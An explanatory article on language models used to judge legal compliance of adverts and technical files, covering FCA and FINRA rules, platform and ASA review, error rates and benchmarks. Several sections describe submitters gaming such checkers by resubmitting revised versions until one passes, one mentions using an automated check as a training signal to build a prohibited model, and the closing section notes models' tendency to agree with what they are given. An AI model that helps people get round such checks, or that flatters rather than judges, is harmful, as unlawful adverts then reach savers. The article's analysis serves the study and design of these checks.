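# Language models as judges of legal compliance when submitters try to pass the check

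## What does it mean for a language model to judge legal compliance?

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Platforms, firms and regulators use such models to decide whether content meets a legal requirement, for instance whether an advert carries its mandatory warnings or whether a technical file backs up the claims in it. A *checker* is the model that makes this decision, together with its instructions and any added tools, such as a search engine. A *submitter* is the person, firm or AI system that sends content for approval and gains if the checker approves it. Submitters therefore have a reason to rewrite content until it passes, and a checker that judges ordinary paperwork well may do much worse on content rewritten in this way.

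### From a rule to a verdict

Suppose a small brewery borrows from the public by offering a three-year bond that pays 9% a year. No exchange lists the bond, so buyers cannot easily sell it, and they may lose everything if the brewery fails. Its web advert has the headline "A secure 9% a year". Because the brewery is not a financial firm, it sends the advert to one for approval, and that firm uses a checker. The advert faces real rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK.

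The FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments* covers high-risk products that ordinary savers may buy under certain conditions, including shares and bonds that are hard to resell. A firm must not approve an advert for one of these products unless the advert carries a risk warning in the FCA's wording. For the brewery's bond, the warning opens "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest", and on a website it must stay fixed at the top of the screen while the reader scrolls. The FCA's *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications* sets out the broader duty described in its title. The FCA tells firms in that section not to call a product "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure" unless the word can be a fair description and the advert clearly and prominently gives all the information that makes it fair.

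Judging compliance starts before the advert arrives, when somebody at the approving firm chooses which provisions to put in the checker's instructions. This is easy to get wrong. The FCA also bans incentives to invest in these products, so an advert offering every buyer a free laptop would break the rules. The brewery could still offer a crate of its own beer, because an exception covers goods that the borrowing company makes itself. A checker given the ban without the exception may well reject an advert that offers the beer.

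Then comes the submission. If the checker receives only the text of the page, it cannot tell where on the screen the warning sits.

A checker needs outside evidence for facts it can't establish from an advert, such as whether the brewery's buildings are collateral for the bond and whether a compensation scheme covers it. Compensation cover also affects the mandatory wording. If a member firm of the scheme issues or manages the investment, and savers could have a claim on the scheme, the firm must leave out the words telling them that they are unlikely to have protection. A checker that compares the warning word for word with the standard text would then reject a correct warning. The evidence may also come from the submitter, who has an interest in how the checker interprets it.

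The model approves the advert, rejects it or, in some set-ups, refers it to a person, with or without giving reasons. An approved advert goes before the public, though approval does not make an unlawful advert lawful. A rejected one goes back to the brewery, which can change it and resubmit it. Some regimes legally require a person to make the decision. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the US, explains that a qualified supervisor, called a "registered principal", must approve adverts to retail customers before use. In such cases, the model's verdict feeds into that person's decision.

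### The two errors and the base rate

| | Checker approves | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advert breaks the rule** | False approval: savers see an unlawful advert | Correct rejection |
| **Advert complies** | Correct approval | False rejection: the brewery loses a lawful advert |

The false approval rate is the share of violating submissions that the checker approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of compliant submissions that it rejects. A checker could bring either rate to zero by giving every submission the same verdict, so neither rate means much without the other. The two errors also harm different people: savers when an unlawful advert is approved, and honest businesses when a lawful one is rejected.

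The *base rate* is the share of all submissions that break the rule. It describes the submissions rather than the checker, but it affects how many errors of each kind the checker makes in use. If a researcher builds a test from equal numbers of lawful and unlawful adverts, the base rate is one half, but the rate on a real platform may be very different.

### Rules and standards

The rows of the table depend on somebody knowing whether the advert breaks the rule. Whether we can safely assume this depends on the kind of requirement. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "carry this warning", from standards, such as "do not mislead" or any duty that depends on words like "material" and "sufficient". In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) attributed the difference to timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas whoever judges the conduct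 decides afterwards what a standard requires. Rules therefore typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the official who later applies them.

Kaplow separated this question from how detailed a law is. The provision on laptops and beer is intricate, but it is still a rule because the FCA settled its content in advance. A checker needs complete instructions and the right facts to apply it. A checker reviewing an advert before publication, however, has to predict what content a regulator or court would later give the word "misleading".

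Rules have their own weakness, because they catch some harmless conduct and miss some that does harm. The brewery could print every word of the warning and still mislead people with its headline. Real provisions also don't divide neatly into rules and standards. The FCA fixes the wording of the warning, but it requires the warning to be prominent too, given the content, size and orientation of the whole advert, and it bans design features that make the warning less visible. A simple text comparison can check the wording but not the prominence, which takes judgment.

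A requirement can also change from one kind to the other, as one in the US is doing now. FINRA has long prohibited brokers from projecting investment performance in their adverts, with limited exceptions, so a checker could treat most forecast returns as violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, approved a new exception in October 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*. The exception takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to FINRA's *Notices*. Brokers may then publish projections if, among other conditions, they have procedures designed to make the advert relevant to the likely finances and aims of its intended audience.

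An early draft required a "reasonable basis" for the assumptions behind a projection. FINRA's *Response to Comments* (2026) removed those words, on the ground that the general standards for fair content give equivalent protection. State securities regulators had wanted firmer limits, including one that would let projections reach retail investors only alongside a broker's recommendation. From February, a checker that rejects every forecast will sometimes be wrong, and it will need to judge whether each forecast misleads its particular readers.

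### The settled core and the uncertain edge

Even a plain rule has doubtful cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and, around it, a "penumbra of debatable cases". Deduction cannot settle the cases in the penumbra, and someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

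The brewery's headline could fall in either region. If nothing backs the bond, "secure" is clearly misleading. If the brewery has pledged its buildings to the bondholders, lawyers would call the bond secured, but a saver may still read "secure" as "safe", and the buildings may sell for less than the brewery owes. Whether the headline misleads then depends on the explanation on the rest of the page and who reads it, and two careful compliance officers could disagree.

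Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that even clear cases of a "vehicle" could be hard to judge. If some patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial, the truck is clearly a vehicle, but a judge has to ask what the rule is for to know whether it excludes this one. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. Compliance work doesn't need a claim that strong, since an advert with no risk warning lacks one under any theory. But Fuller's point matters for a checker that reacts to surface wording, because "No return is guaranteed" contains the suspect word "guaranteed" and still does what the FCA would like an advert to do.

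*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why it can be uncertain whether a term applies, ambiguity and vagueness. A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "secure" can mean "backed by collateral" or "safe". It is vague if it has one meaning with unclear limits. "Misleading" is vague, for example, because it is unclear how much a page must explain before its headline stops being misleading. Better instructions can resolve ambiguity by picking a meaning, but vagueness remains even when the instructions are fairly detailed.

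Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a model will give one confident answer to a case that is truly open, without showing that the case was borderline. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue under a law against books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a classic borderline case under such a law, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that.

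A compliance officer also has to say yes or no, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that people and institutions settle open questions all the time. They see the difference in procedure. An institution typically leaves traceable reasoning with an identifiable author, and people can appeal its decision. A model's verdict typically comes with none of these unless the organisation running the checker supplies them.

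### Expert agreement in place of an answer key

A checker is hard to score because many submissions have no undisputed correct answer. Decisions by courts and regulators come closest, but they exist only for the cases that reached a court or regulator. The usual substitute is a panel of qualified people who judge the same content, and their majority or agreed verdict is treated as correct. *Expert agreement* is the degree to which their individual verdicts match.

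A raw percentage makes agreement look better than it is. Suppose two compliance lawyers each read the same 100 adverts, and each rejects 10. They both approve 85, both reject 5 and split on the remaining 10, so they agree on 90%. But two people who each rejected one advert in ten at random would already agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

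kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two lawyers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If each lawyer had rejected half of the adverts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so kappas from collections with different base rates are hard to compare.

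Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is read on the same scale as kappa, and for the two lawyers it comes to about 0.45. Its advantage is that it can be used with any number of experts, even if some of them skipped an advert, and can treat a near miss on a graded scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. For kappa, many authors use a scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", though Landis and Koch themselves called the cut-offs arbitrary.

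Experts may disagree because the standard is vague, because they assumed different facts, or because some of them rushed, and a low agreement figure does not identify the cause. A high figure also does not make the experts right, because lawyers trained in the same way can share a mistake. If agreement among experts is only 0.44, a checker that departs from their majority on some adverts may be making errors or may be adopting a reading that a respectable minority of lawyers would defend, and its score does not distinguish the two. Running several models and counting their votes does not solve this problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models might be more troubling than a split, because it creates the illusion of a uniquely correct reading.

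### Submitters who adapt

The brewery might get its advert wrong in good faith. For example, its marketing manager might copy the short version of the warning, which the FCA allows only where a marketing provider's character limit leaves no room for the full one. When the checker rejects the advert and gives the reason, the manager puts in the full text. The original mistake had nothing to do with how the checker works.

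An *adaptive submitter* changes the content in response to earlier verdicts. The manager becomes one by correcting the warning, which is harmless because it brings the advert closer to the law. The problem is *compliance gaming*, which means changing content so that it passes the check without removing what makes it unlawful or defeats the rule's purpose. If the brewery learns that its headline caused a rejection, it can correct the impression the headline gives, or it can look for a version that gives readers the same impression and passes.

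A test on fixed examples cannot measure how well a checker catches violations when submitters adapt to its verdicts. The tester runs a set of adverts through the checker and reports an average, without revising any advert in response to a verdict. An adaptive submitter can learn something from each rejection and keep revising until the checker approves a version, which is the one the public sees. If the checker wrongly approves even a few of the many possible versions, a persistent submitter has a fair chance of finding one. The false approval rate from a fixed test can therefore be accurate for honest mistakes but too low for adaptive submitters. How much too low depends on the number of attempts, how much each rejection reveals and how much effort another version takes, which is almost none for a submitter with its own language model. To measure the difference, a tester has to let someone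 revise adverts in response to the verdicts and then count the violations that the checker approves.

The FCA already guards against the same behaviour in another kind of test. Before processing a saver's order in response to certain direct offers of these high-risk investments, a firm has to assess whether the investment is appropriate for that person, often with a set of questions. If the person fails, the firm may explain why in broad terms but must not say which answers caused the failure. It has to ask different questions the next time, and after a second failure the person must wait at least 24 hours before trying again. The FCA explains that a client could otherwise change the answers without understanding any more than before. An organisation that runs a checker has to strike a similar balance, because the manager who copied the wrong warning needs a reason specific enough to act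 on, but a submitter probing for a false approval can use the same reason.

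## Where do language models already check content, and what does an approval settle?

### Platforms

The largest documented users of these checkers are advertising platforms. Google reviews adverts with models built on Gemini, its family of language models. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, the models analyse signals such as account age, behaviour patterns and campaign structure. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts in 2025, and more than 99% of them never reached a viewer. That is about 23 million adverts a day, so software must make nearly all of these decisions. The 99% covers only the adverts that Google caught. It leaves out any unlawful adverts that Google approved and never noticed, so it doesn't measure the models' accuracy.

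Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also begun to use more advanced AI across its platforms and to rely less on outside contractors. In an earlier test, new language models detected impersonations of celebrities better than the company's existing software and its human reviewers did, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that in early tests the AI found twice as much content offering or seeking sex as human teams did, and cut error rates by more than 60%. The 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the starting rate and whether it refers to false approvals, false rejections or both. People still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account.

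In October 2026 Meta introduced a language model to find adverts that it suspects of leading people to illegal material elsewhere. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) quotes the company's description of them as "seemingly benign ad content". Such an advert may contain nothing unlawful, so a checker that reads only the advert has little evidence to use. *Meta запустила ШІ інструменти для виявлення прихованих матеріалів про сексуальне насильство* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that Meta now also examines where adverts lead and can block the destination and act against the accounts involved. A separate AI agent searches Meta's own defences for weaknesses. Сизов gives no error rates for the new model and does not mention whether a person confirms the adverts it flags, so it is unclear whether the model decides cases or only refers them.

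### Regulators

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds to enforce its code, monitors adverts that are already public. The ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes software that collects adverts from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models pick out the adverts relevant to a topic and flag possible breaches, and the ASA's experts then decide whether to act. The ASA's *Briefing note on our Active Ad Monitoring system* adds that investigators receive the likely breaches as organised lists. Advertisers don't submit anything to the system, so they get no quick verdict to learn from, which makes it harder to probe than a platform's software.

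The system has become central to the ASA's work. It processed 28 million adverts in 2024 and identified 94% of the 33,903 adverts that advertisers amended or withdrew that year, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*. In 2025 it processed more than twice as many, 59.6 million, but the number amended or removed fell by about a third to 22,383, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The totals do not explain the fall. Advertisers may have complied better, or the ASA may have looked at different topics.

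A trial on alcohol adverts comes closest to the kind of checking described in the previous section. The ASA used a language model to check the text and images of nearly 6,000 paid adverts from early 2025 against the alcohol rules in the UK advertising code. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA also gave the model examples from past rulings and the principles its experts apply. The experts then reviewed the adverts the model flagged. According to the ASA's *Pulse report alcohol advertising*, about 96% of the adverts were likely to comply and 1–3% appeared to break the rules. Among adverts for alcohol-free products, about 48% had potential problems, mostly missing or unclear information about alcoholic strength.

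Because the experts reviewed only what the model flagged, any violation it missed would count as a compliant advert. The 96% therefore relies partly on the model's judgments, and the ASA's summary gives no false approval rate that could be used to correct it. I expect the alcohol-free result to be more reliable, because the requirement to state a drink's strength is about as clear as advertising law gets.

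Other authorities also use AI to search or assist. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, gave its staff a language model called Elsa for jobs such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The staff still make the decisions. The FDA announced in September 2025 that it was also using AI to monitor and review drug adverts. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told the news agency Reuters, whose investigation of Meta appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that it has built an AI system to scan adverts on Meta's platforms. The ministry credits stricter regulation with a 96% fall in investment scam adverts, but Taiwan was also forcing platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, so the scanner's own contribution is unknown.

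### Errors in the field

The most detailed evidence about errors on a platform comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. Meta's automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned an advertiser only if the estimate was 95% or higher. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more. If the estimates were accurate, nine in ten of the advertisers scored at 90% were frauds, and Meta would not have banned any of them on that score. A high threshold protects honest advertisers but also approves more fraudulent ones.

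Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in testing they led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

Money also affected the error rates. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. The limit counted revenue lost from blocking lawful adverts by mistake as well as from blocking scams, so each false rejection left the team less room to remove real scams. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

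The same documents show why it is hard to score a platform's checker. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a Meta presentation. A checker that applied Meta's policies perfectly would have approved about three-quarters of the examples the police had reported. Improving the model would not have helped, because the fault was in the policies.

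Outsiders have also tested platforms by submitting prohibited adverts. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, created adverts that offered a return of 10% a week. They began to run within 20 minutes, and more than 20,000 people saw them. But Horwitz bought the adverts through agencies with specially protected accounts, on which a flagged advert stays up until a person has reviewed it. In an early test without that protection, Meta's systems shut flagged adverts down immediately. The result is therefore good evidence that Meta's commercial arrangements let bad adverts run, but weak evidence about how well its software recognises them. Before the adverts ran, Meta's advertising tool had also offered ten AI-generated variants, some with new promises of income, so a submitter may not need its own language model to produce more versions.

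Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes a test by a US campaign group, probably from early 2024. The group submitted a Facebook advert promoting alcohol to teenagers. Facebook rejected it, then approved it within minutes after a small change to the text, although the picture still showed alcohol. The next day the group resubmitted the original version, and Facebook approved that too. Because the unedited advert also passed, the first approval may reflect inconsistent verdicts rather than a successful attempt to game the check. To find out which, a tester would have to resubmit the same advert many times as well as editing it.

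Most other field evidence consists of violating adverts that somebody found after publication. In September 2026 the same group reported that Meta had run more than 300 adverts in 2026 containing suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which reached more than 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). Meta had removed about half by September 1 and took down the rest after hearing about them. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* found thousands of new adverts for apps that create fake nude images of real people, all run after Meta had announced technology designed to find such adverts. Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) responds to similar reports from India and says its systems had disabled several of the adverts and the accounts behind them before anyone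 alerted the company.

Counts like these show that serious violations get through, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of false approvals, because nobody outside Meta knows how many similar adverts it rejected. The counts may also be too low. Meta knew that Japanese regulators were searching its public library of adverts to judge how well it dealt with scams. Reuters reported that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's Japanese users most often searched to find scam adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Stone replied that this removes the adverts from the platform as well as the library. That is true, but the library then gives too favourable a picture of the scams those searches miss.

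None of these results measures a language model's performance alone. Platform review combines language models with older software, human reviewers, and exceptions for valued customers, and any of these could cause a false approval.

### What an approval does in law

A platform's approval allows an advert to run under the platform's own terms. It doesn't establish that the advert is lawful, and the advertiser stays liable. In the US, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a deceptive advert under Section 5 of the FTC Act even if every platform approved it, and it doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone.

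The platform's own liability is more contested. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Tech Transparency Project points out that this protection does not cover federal crimes, and that the abuse images it found were in adverts that Meta had approved and been paid to show. In County of Santa Clara's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a Californian county is suing Meta over scam adverts, in a complaint that contains allegations rather than findings.

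The brewery from the previous section needs an approval with more legal force. Under section 21 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that the FCA has not authorised may not promote an investment unless an authorised firm has approved the content or an exemption applies. Breaking this ban is a crime. The approving firm is responsible to the FCA for whether the advert meets the FCA's rules. If the firm's checker wrongly approves the headline, the firm has broken the rules, even if another company built the model. The brewery could still be committing an offence too, because section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a materially misleading statement in order to persuade people to invest, even if somebody else approved the statement.

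Clearance from a regulator sometimes settles very little. A company that sells securities to the American public normally files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and sales cannot begin until the statement takes effect. Under Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933, the fact that a statement has taken effect does not mean the Commission has found it accurate, and it is unlawful to tell buyers otherwise.

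Other regulators do promise to stand by their advice. A company can ask the FTC for a formal opinion on something it plans to do. If the Commission approves the plan, it will not take action against the company for following that advice in good faith. The company must have given the Commission all the relevant information, completely and accurately, and must stop promptly if the Commission withdraws the opinion. The FCA gives a similar assurance to anyone who follows its written individual guidance in the circumstances it addresses. That assurance binds only the FCA, so a customer who lost money can still sue.

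Informal advice is riskier to rely on. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local agents of a government insurer told farmers in Idaho that it would cover their reseeded wheat, but the insurer's published regulations excluded it. The US Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover their losses, even though they hadn't known about the exclusion. A business that relied on a US agency's checker would probably face the same difficulty, unless some law gave the checker's verdict more weight.

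### Limits on automated decisions

Other laws restrict how far an organisation can leave a decision to software. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. It belongs to individuals, so a sole trader who lost an advertising account might be able to use it, but a brewery that trades as a company could not.

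Adding a person at the end of the process does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatically producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the output of a checker that officially only advises might count as an automated decision if the person who signs off nearly always follows it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of the law. It allows more decisions without people, subject to safeguards such as a right to human intervention, and treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

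Germany has a stricter test for public authorities. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", meaning room for judgment that the courts will respect. This test resembles Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards but doesn't match it exactly, because a vague word such as "misleading" does not by itself give an authority a margin of assessment. The courts usually decide what such words mean.

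The EU's Digital Services Act protects people whose content a platform removes. The platform must give them reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. All but small platforms must also let them complain, and may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. Platforms within the Act's reporting rules must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. These provisions help an honest advertiser whose advert is wrongly rejected. But the Act does not require a person to look at an advert before a platform approves it, so a platform can wrongly approve an advert that no person has reviewed. FINRA is unusual in requiring a person, a qualified supervisor, to approve brokers' adverts.

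### The case for cheap compliance

Some lawyers would like an automated check to carry more legal weight. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) cite a study that found that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. They expect AI agents to take over much of this work, including tracking changes in the law, filing reports and corresponding with regulators. If they are right, the cost of meeting any given rule will fall as AI improves, and a rule that would be too expensive today may be affordable later. They expect some costs to remain, because some tasks inherently need human input and software can't shorten mandatory delays, such as a six-month wait.

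They focus mainly on the regulation of AI itself, where lawmakers worry about acting too early or too late. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is an imaginary law against the unauthorised export of AI models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could determine whether a model falls under the law. The system would have to misclassify no more than 1% of the models outside the law and no more than 1% of those inside it, cost at most $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could review. The numbers are placeholders for lawmakers to change.

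Even so, the 1% limits are less strict than they look. The sample clause does not specify which cases the Secretary should use to measure the error rates, and a rate measured on a fixed test can be too low for submitters who adapt. The limits also apply to each check rather than to all of a submitter's attempts together. If each new version of a prohibited submission had an independent 1% chance of approval, a submitter who tried 100 versions would get at least one approved about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

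O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that use an approved system properly. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A statute could treat use of the system as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence lawsuits. A firm would lose this protection if it gave the system incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated it into a wrong verdict.

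These conditions resemble the FTC's terms for relying on its opinions. They work well against a submitter who lies, but less well against one who keeps revising until a version passes. Suppose the brewery submits 30 versions of its advert, each complete and with accurate supporting facts, and publishes the one that passes. It has hidden nothing from the checker, so to withdraw the protection, a regulator would have to show that the brewery was gaming the check rather than correcting its advert, and would need a record of the 29 rejected versions.

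O’Keefe and Frazier also imagine firms' compliance systems asking a regulator's AI for guidance and getting an answer almost instantly. That would greatly help an honest firm with a doubtful case, but it would also mean that each extra attempt to pass took little time or effort. They describe a similar danger in their own example, where a malicious developer could use the automated test as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to catch. They write that compliance systems should "ideally be robust" to manipulation, and that regulators would need to be confident that the systems achieve the intended safety results in practice. Much of the saving depends on that confidence, since a regulator who has to recheck approvals by hand is paying for both the old process and the new one.

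## How accurate are the verdicts when nobody is trying to fool the checker?

To check the brewery's advert, a model has to know what the FCA's rules require, apply each one to the page, and notice problems that nobody has pointed out, such as small print that contradicts the headline. A model that does one of these well may still fail at another. In a Polish exam from 2025, GPT-4.1 got 74% of the questions about the law right but failed the part where it had to apply that law to a case. Most of the detailed tests used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, so the age of each model matters.

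### Answering questions about the law

The most recent evidence on legal questions comes from a contest about the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 open questions, ranging from how the Act defines "risk" to the duties of a contractor that adapts a vendor's AI system to run a region's gas supply. For each question they listed up to five points that a correct answer had to contain, and usually the provisions it should cite. By August 2026 they had tested five specialised assistants and three general-purpose systems, two of which used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the second quarter of that year.

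GPT-5.5 with a tool for retrieving passages from the Act covered 95% of the required points and answered 89% of the questions completely. The two best specialised assistants did about equally well, and the weakest answered only 63% completely. Citations varied more, with the best assistant finding 96% of the expected provisions down to the right paragraph and a search-based system from early 2025 finding 54%. Nearly every answer had a suitably professional tone, whether or not it was correct, so tone does not indicate accuracy.

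In a harder round, a simulated user told each system that its answer might be wrong and asked again. GPT-5.5 with the retrieval tool still answered 89% of the questions completely, but its score with web search fell from 89% to 85%. The weak search-based system improved from 71% to 77%, apparently because the challenge prompted it to correct poor first answers.

Some of the failures may be due to the marking. The two questions that systems failed most often required a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counted as wrong. Other failures were mistakes in applying the law. In one question, a company wanted to put a high-risk system to a new use that its lawyers had found to carry no risk under the Act. The highest-scoring assistant said that the company must still keep logs for at least six months, but the correct answer was that it did not have to. The marking could also miss errors, because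 an answer that contained every required point passed even if it added something false.

The Polish exam results, from slightly older models, are less favourable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three 2025 models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts in Poland. In the 50-question multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% because it finished only 30 questions in the hour.

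All three used a research tool the team had built to look up statutes and past rulings. This tool had raised GPT-4.1's score from 78% to 88% on earlier exams, but it added only two points on the 2025 exam. In a later trial, GPT-4.1 reached 84% with a simpler tool. A checker's legal knowledge therefore depends partly on the search software around the model. The examiners had expected more than 90% from candidates who could look up the law.

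### Applying a given rule to a document

A company that wants to sell a "high-risk" AI system in the EU, such as one that screens job applicants, must first assess whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The main evidence is the system's technical documentation. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge such documents as people with legal training do.

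Hardly any real documentation is public, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about fictional AI systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, from exam monitoring to emergency dispatch, and five articles of the Act, which deal with risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle breach of one article. The breach had to lie in the AI system itself, not in a false or incomplete description of it, so these excerpts represent submitters who describe a flawed product honestly.

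Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers provided the human scores. Three of them read each excerpt and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply with the relevant article. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, slightly too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one unusually harsh and one unusually lenient, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. But some cases divided the annotators sharply, such as a credit-scoring excerpt that received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The Act was also new, and no court had yet interpreted it.

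Ten models, released between 2024 and summer 2025, then scored the same excerpts with nearly the same instructions. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores, using a weighted form of Cohen's kappa. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a score two points off counts four times as much as a score one point off.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Scored above the median expert | Scored below the median expert |
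|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts. It matched their median exactly on 60% of the excerpts and was more than one point away on only 7 of the 120. Its kappa of 0.863 doesn't show that it agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another (0.651), because it was compared with their median, which smooths out individual quirks that the 0.651 includes.

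A better test leaves out one expert at a time and measures whether the model's judgements or that expert's are closer to those of the remaining experts. Marino and colleagues ran it on 60 excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of the three, and the other seven models for none. On this evidence, the best models of mid-2025 were about as reliable as one more legally trained annotator, at least when somebody had already chosen the article and supplied its text. Most of the experts were not lawyers who specialise in the AI Act, so the test does not show that the models were as reliable as such specialists.

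Accuracy can be higher still when the rule is clear-cut. Before the Polish chamber considers an appeal, it must establish that the appellant filed on time, paid the right fee and sent the other side a copy. Karp and colleagues had models extract the relevant facts from 101 cases, then used ordinary code to calculate the deadline. GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on yes-or-no items and 98.1% on items such as dates and fees. This approach suits rules in Kaplow's sense, which leave only the facts to be determined. However, the percentages make the model look slightly better than it is, because violations were rare. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that called every appeal punctual would have been right 96% of the time.

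### Lenient and strict checkers

A single agreement score doesn't show the direction of the errors. In the table above, o3 and Grok 3 mini have almost the same kappa, but o3 mostly scored documents too low and Grok 3 mini mostly scored them too high. An honest company would therefore be at more risk with o3, which could fail a compliant document, while the public would be at more risk with Grok 3 mini, which could pass a document that doesn't comply.

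The most lenient model was o3 mini, which gave a higher score than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower score on only 1.7%, even though Marino and colleagues had instructed the models to be rigorous. They gave that instruction partly to counter the known tendency of language models to agree with whatever they are given.

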